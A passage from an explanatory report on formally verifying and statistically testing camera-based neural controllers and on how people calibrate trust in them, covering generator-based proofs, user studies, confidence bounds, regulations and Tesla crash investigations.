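The proof assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera might capture. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch that begins about 300 metres down the runway. In Chakraborty and Bansal's simulations of the same task, a side marking misled a network when the aircraft started 110 metres down the runway. A generator trained without such markings is unlikely to produce one, so the proof would not cover that failure.

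To check the generator, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce. This exposed a serious flaw in an alternative version, which apparently drew only the stretches of runway between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out the dashes. But the check can't reveal conditions missing from the training images, such as different weather. Katz and colleagues also restricted each latent variable to between −0.8 and 0.8, because values closer to the original limits of −1 and 1 often produced visible defects. This hardly affected the distances, but it shows that choosing which images to cover is partly a matter of judgement.

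### Larger images and networks

The most advanced results so far appear to be in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which studies a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and another uses this estimate and the car's true speed to control the brakes 20 times a second. The paper divides the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

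| Images and method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Both greyscale rows use the same generator, so the improvement comes from the proof method. Bounds that start from the car's initial state widen at every step. Akinwande and colleagues therefore calculate them only up to an intermediate step, then work backwards from a collision to show that no state within them can lead to one. This settled 3,774 of the greyscale cells. In colour, they had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells.

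Poor vision can't explain most of the unsafe cells. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so at 30 m/s it needs about 57 metres to stop. By this calculation, even with perfect vision, the car is too close to stop in nearly a third of the starting states.

The colour generator has one latent variable, the height of the sun between 0 and 90 degrees, so the proof covers a range of conditions that a person can understand, unlike proofs using earlier generators, whose latent variables had no direct physical meaning. The proof even allows the sun to change height at every step, which is more variation than a real car would face. However, the generator was trained on simulated images, and there is no formal guarantee that its images match those of a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues also do not claim to rule out rounding errors in the software that calculates the bounds.

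The colour results use a small convolutional network to estimate distance, because good bounds for attention are still an open problem. The researchers compared three networks by the number of cells they could prove safe in about ten GPU-hours.

| Distance network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
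| Large, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate network is the hardest to verify, so a developer who needs a proof may have to accept worse vision.

Cai and colleagues had already verified most of an easier colour version, in which the car acts ten times a second, using roughly 3,600 GPU-hours. Their generator has 3.86 million parameters. If they paired it with the large attention network, the whole system had about 5.6 million, which would make it the largest of its kind verified so far. Many current VLA models rely heavily on attention and have three billion parameters or more, over 500 times as many. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32.

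### Which near-identical pairs a proof covers

Pixel limits and generators cover different pairs. The table shows whether each set would include the second image of a pair.

| Second image | Small pixel limit | Taxiing generator | Colour braking generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise added | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |
| Sun at a different height | Only if barely visible | No | Yes |
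| Different part of a centreline dash in view | No | Yes | No |
| Unfamiliar marking on the ground | No | No | No |
| Camera slightly turned | No | No | No |

A proof based on a generator therefore may not cover a computed perturbation that changes each pixel by one grey level, and one based on pixel distance may not cover a change in the weather. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by allowing noise on top of the generated images.

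A larger pixel limit would not solve the problem of camera shifts. In the example frame, any Euclidean limit that allows a one-pixel camera shift also allows the ball to move ten pixels. If that movement requires a different action, a policy that plays correctly would fail the test.

For whole-pixel shifts, the tester can try every case. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction produce only 49 images, including the original, so running the policy on all of them shows whether any of these shifts changes the action for that frame. The test doesn't cover every change a real camera can cause, because turning the camera can shift the image by a fraction of a pixel and moving it changes the perspective.

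A generator could cover a range of camera angles if the angle were one of its inputs. In the braking generator, the latent variable adjusts only brightness and colour, while the distance determines where things appear. The camera angle would therefore have to be added as an input alongside the distance, and the training images would have to come from cameras at many angles. Even small changes in geometry can be difficult to reproduce. The training image that Katz and colleagues' generator matched worst differed from the generated image by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. The proof would also take longer, because dividing the range of camera angles into 20 steps, for example, would turn the 10,000 braking cells into 200,000.

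## What the results justify in trusting a controller

Nobody can watch a controller in every situation before deciding whether to use it, so people see it succeed in some cases and expect it to succeed in similar ones. Inconsistent actions on near-identical images are evidence against that expectation, but how much they should count depends on what the controller is used for.

### From inconsistency to distrust

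*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) tested how trust spreads from one task to another. The 32 participants watched a household robot and a simulated self-driving car succeed or fail at tasks, then rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the machine with other tasks. For the household robot, ratings for the observed task differed by an average of 0.28 points from ratings for a task of the same kind, and by 1.78 points from ratings for a different kind of task.

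A controller's success in one case is a reason to trust it in cases that people consider similar only if it tends to succeed or fail in all of them alike. Inconsistent actions on near-identical images are counterexamples, because success on one image didn't predict success on the other. Each success people observe is therefore weaker evidence about the cases they haven't observed.

Unpredictable failures can make a more capable system worse in use. Suppose one robot always works in daylight and never under lamplight. Its owner soon learns to use it only by day, and it stops failing. A second robot also always works in daylight, and it works in half of all lamplit scenes, with no pattern that a person can see. Its owner sees a few successes under the lamp and starts using it equally by day and by night, so it fails in a quarter of its runs. The second robot is at least as good as the first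 in every scene, but its owner can't tell which lamplit scenes it can handle.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) prove in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one when people choose where to use it, and they give evidence that this matters for language models. They collected 18,972 examples in which people saw how a model answered one question and judged whether it would answer another correctly. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because people became overconfident. Nobody seems to have repeated this study with controllers.

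### The case for judging by results

People are inconsistent too. In Ghildyal and Liu's test of shifted photographs, viewers failed to answer "same" for 6.7% of the identical pairs. A controller that acts inconsistently on rare images can still be safer than one that never does. Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second and 0.1% of them, or 36 an hour, are inconsistent. If one in a million of those inconsistent decisions causes a crash, the car crashes about once every 28,000 hours. A rival controller that is never inconsistent but always brakes too late on wet roads might crash once every 10,000 hours.

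This is a good objection to rejecting a controller over a single inconsistent pair, but it is weaker when many machines run the same policy, because they share its faults. A new type of road marking could mislead thousands of cars on the same day, while human drivers mostly make their mistakes at different times.

The disagreement depends largely on where the evidence comes from. If the test situations are a random sample of those in which the controller will work, the measured crash rate already includes the effects of inconsistent actions, and nobody has to assume anything about similarity. If the controller moves to another town or kitchen, the measured rate still applies only if the new situations resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the policy, and inconsistent actions are a reason to doubt that they do.

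A long record of successful runs should outweigh a few cases of inconsistent actions on near-identical images if the robot works behind a fence under fixed factory lamps. Those cases deserve more weight for a home robot that will operate in thousands of unfamiliar rooms. In either setting, the most useful evidence is how often the robot fails in representative use, compared with whatever does the job now. It also matters whether the inconsistent actions occur mostly in conditions that an operator can recognise and avoid, and whether a supervisor would have time to step in.

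### Showing people critical states

A few well-chosen examples might help people judge a controller better than a success rate does. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, showed people states in which the choice of action matters a great deal. With Q as the action score, a state s is critical if

max_a Q(s, a) − average_a Q(s, a) > t

where t is a chosen threshold. Take the earlier Pong scores of 0.62, 0.60 and −0.30. The action margin is only 0.02, but the best score exceeds the average by 0.31. The measure can therefore pick out a state in which a bad action would be costly even if two good ones are available.

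In one experiment, 72 people learned about a Pong policy and said in which states they would take control from it. Seeing the policy choose a wrong action in a critical state clearly lowered their trust. Leaving an important state out of the critical set did not, although the omission suggested that the policy would miss some balls. Almost half the people who had seen only correct behaviour still took control in a critical state like one the policy had handled well.

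In another experiment, 60 people compared two simulated driving policies with similar crash rates, one per 700 time steps and one per 640. The slightly worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations. Participants saw either ten critical states for each policy, a one-minute drive, or randomly chosen states. Only those who saw critical states took control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one. They also tended to report more trust in the better policy, but most of these differences were not significant. The driving policies received positions and speeds, not camera images.

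Huang, Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether to trust a policy that performs very well in training but treats the wrong states as critical. They suspect people should not trust it, because it will probably fail somewhere outside its training conditions.

### Using image pairs as explanations

A pair of similar images on which a controller acts differently can help people find a fault. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, asked 60 people which of two agents playing Space Invaders was faulty. The agents had almost the same average score, but one couldn't see its own ship. Participants watched a video of each agent, then studied 20 game frames, each beside a similar frame on which the agent would act differently. A network generated the similar frames for half the participants, and the other half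 saw the closest matches from 25 million recorded frames.

| Changed frames | Right agent after the videos | Right agent after the pairs | Found the exact fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Closest recorded | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The drop from 63% to 47% is a difference of five people, so it could be chance. But the recorded frames clearly helped much less. Many differed from the original in several ways, with extra aliens or a moved ship, and participants couldn't tell which difference mattered. The generated frames had small flaws, such as missing shots, but stayed close to the original. A tester who wants to explain a fault to others should therefore choose a pair of frames that differ as little as possible.

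People who understand a policy may still not rely on it sensibly. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), 81 people studied three Pac-Man agents with different goals. Generated image pairs raised the average score for identifying what each agent attended to most from 0.8 to 1.65 out of 3. The pairs made no significant difference when people chose which agent should play for them.

People can also conclude too much from the examples they see. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a small study in which participants could search for clips of an agent to test their guesses about its behaviour. Those who had guessed correctly could confirm their guesses, but confirmation bias made some others more confident without good reason. Correcting mistakes may help people remember how an agent behaves. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan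 (2025) found that people retained a simple robot's policy better after correcting deliberately wrong demonstrations and explaining their reasoning.

No published study appears to have shown people inconsistent actions on near-identical camera images and then measured whether they used the controller appropriately. Such a study would have to include both good and bad controllers because, as *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) points out, researchers can't tell whether trust is warranted unless they vary the system's accuracy.

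### How people read success rates and consistency

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people online to judge robots on 16 real tasks, and excluded 11 participants from the analysis. Participants received different combinations of success rates and descriptions of failures, then watched the robot succeed or fail. Higher success rates made them more confident. But the stated rate averaged only about 76% when they were most confident, so they may have expected too much.

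A success rate for the requested task was the only information that significantly improved participants' predictions, to 61.9% correct. That is still worse than always predicting success, which should have been right about 66% of the time because that was the tasks' average success rate. The researchers counted neutral answers as predictions of failure, which may have lowered the 61.9% figure.

Participants also wanted to know how a robot fails. Between 63% and 71% found descriptions of failures useful, and some of the 14 people in a follow-up with a real robot asked whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone. An owner can learn what to avoid from a description such as "misses the cup when the lamp is off", but not from a rate such as 90%.

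Consistency can mislead as well. In interviews about language models for *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), one participant trusted an answer more after receiving it ten times. A controller that makes the same mistake on both images of every pair would also look reliable. Striking errors can reduce trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet on an AI system's answers. After some confidently wrong answers, they became more cautious, and their average bet fell from 7 to 5 cents. They also became worse at judging when the system was right, and the share of correct bets fell from 89% to 78%.

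### What 3,000 clean pairs can show

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 independent pairs from the conditions of use and finds no inconsistent action. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

If a controller acts consistently on all n pairs of near-identical images in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of inconsistent actions is about 3/n. For 3,000 pairs, that bound is 0.1%. At that rate, a controller that makes ten decisions a second would take one inconsistent action every 100 seconds on average. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out a rate of 0.1%.

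| Clean pairs | Upper limit on the rate | Average time between inconsistent actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 seconds |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 17 minutes |
| 108,000 | 0.0028% | 1 hour |
| 108 million | 0.0000028% | 1,000 hours |

These times assume that every decision involves an image change like those in the test. If the test covered flickering lamps but a lamp flickers only once a day in use, flicker will cause inconsistent actions much less often. The averages also don't show whether inconsistent decisions are clustered. Ten in a row add up to a second of wrong steering, which can take a car out of its lane.

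### When the limit is too low

The calculation fails if the pairs aren't independent. Suppose the 3,000 pairs come from 100 recordings, with 30 frames from each. If all the frames in a recording pass or fail together, the tester really has only 100 cases, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 3%. For partial dependence, a common correction is

effective number of pairs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames per recording and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 pairs are worth about 440, and the limit is 0.7%. A test without failures contains no information about ρ, so it is safest to take one pair from each recording or to count recordings instead of frames.

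Unrepresentative pairs can distort the estimate more. If a tenth of the controller's work is at night and every pair comes from the daytime, the test doesn't measure consistency at night. In the worst case, every decision at night is inconsistent, and the overall rate of inconsistency is slightly above 10%. Testing more daytime pairs would not rule this out.

The test may also miss faults. If the tolerance and the checks catch only 80% of inconsistent actions, the limit rises to 0.125%. The formula doesn't apply if the tester sets the tolerance after seeing the results, or repairs the policy and then reuses the same pairs. Any update to the policy requires a new test.

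### Reporting a test

Readers need enough detail to judge these problems. Mazouni and colleagues found that tests of policies have differed widely in their goals and assumptions. A count of inconsistent actions therefore means little by itself. The table shows what a report might contain, using invented results for a robot arm that picks up cups.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy and conditions of use | Version 2.1, one kitchen, day and night |
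| How the tester drew the pairs | One random frame from each of 3,000 runs, with the lamp dimmed by 10 to 40% |
| Check of the correct action | Same cup position, and an expert made the same reach in a sample of 200 |
| Tolerance | 5 mm at the gripper; repeated runs on one image differed by up to 1 mm |
| Rate and 95% interval | 3 of 3,000, or 0.1% (0.02% to 0.29%) |
| Worst case | 6 cm change, found by a separate search of 10,000 images |
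| Response to necessary changes | Reach shifted by 9.5 cm when the cup moved 10 cm |
| Effect on the task | Of 400 paired runs, 9 changed from success to failure and 2 from failure to success |

The report should list the worst case on its own line because including pairs found by deliberate search would inflate the rate. It could also give the response to necessary changes as part of a GroundFscore. It should describe the three inconsistent actions in words and include the exact images.

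Mazouni and colleagues describe statistical model checking as a way to measure the effect on the task. It simulates many complete runs and estimates how often the policy breaks a rule, and how far off that estimate might be. One group applied it to a simplified racing task. The method treats the policy as a black box but needs a formal model of the task that a computer can run, which would be hard to write for a kitchen.

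### Laws and standards

Official texts call for robustness but leave most of these choices to the developer. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no tolerance or maximum rate.

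These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety rules.

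For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't cope with a situation. A typical example is a car that steers wrongly when a shadow crosses the road. Developers following the standard look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Searching for inconsistent actions is one way to find the unknown scenarios, but the standard doesn't specify how many image pairs to test.

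The closest guidance on this subject comes from aviation. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists or works with people, the EU Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to verify that the model is stable throughout them, so that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. The agency also asks for tests in adverse conditions. But stability alone would be a poor goal for the car that had to pass an obstacle on one side or the other.

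### Investigations of camera-based driving

None of the main US crash investigations of Tesla's driver assistance appears to document different actions on a near-identical pair of images. The closest case is a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. A Tesla using Autopilot, which then combined cameras with radar, steered out of its lane and into a barrier between the motorway and an exit. In its 2020 report, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the system's limitations and the driver's distraction. The driver had told his family that the car had veered towards the same spot before.

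If the car also passed that spot normally on other days, investigators could have compared images from those trips with images from the crash to check whether a small difference in light or lane markings changed the steering. The published findings include no such comparison, so the crash shows a dangerous failure but not necessarily an inconsistent action.

Complaints of sudden braking are another possible source of evidence. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after receiving 354 complaints in nine months that Tesla cars had braked unexpectedly. Braking on a clear road could well be an inconsistent action, but a complaint contains the driver's account, not the image that the network received. A later NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2024, concerned four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Those conditions can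 hide what the controller needs to detect, so images taken in them would not be near-identical to a clear image of the same road.

Even basic data are often missing. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. It set aside about half of them, some because the data were insufficient and others because the crash had a different cause or Autopilot was not in use. The agency noted that Tesla mainly receives data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes.

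A matching image is even harder to get, because there is little reason to keep a record of an uneventful trip past the same place. Even if one exists, the traffic, speed or software may have differed between the trips. Ordinary video compression can also remove the cause, as saving the altered Pong frame would have done. To test a suspected pair properly, investigators would need the exact network inputs from both trips, any earlier frames the network used, and the software version running at the time of the crash.
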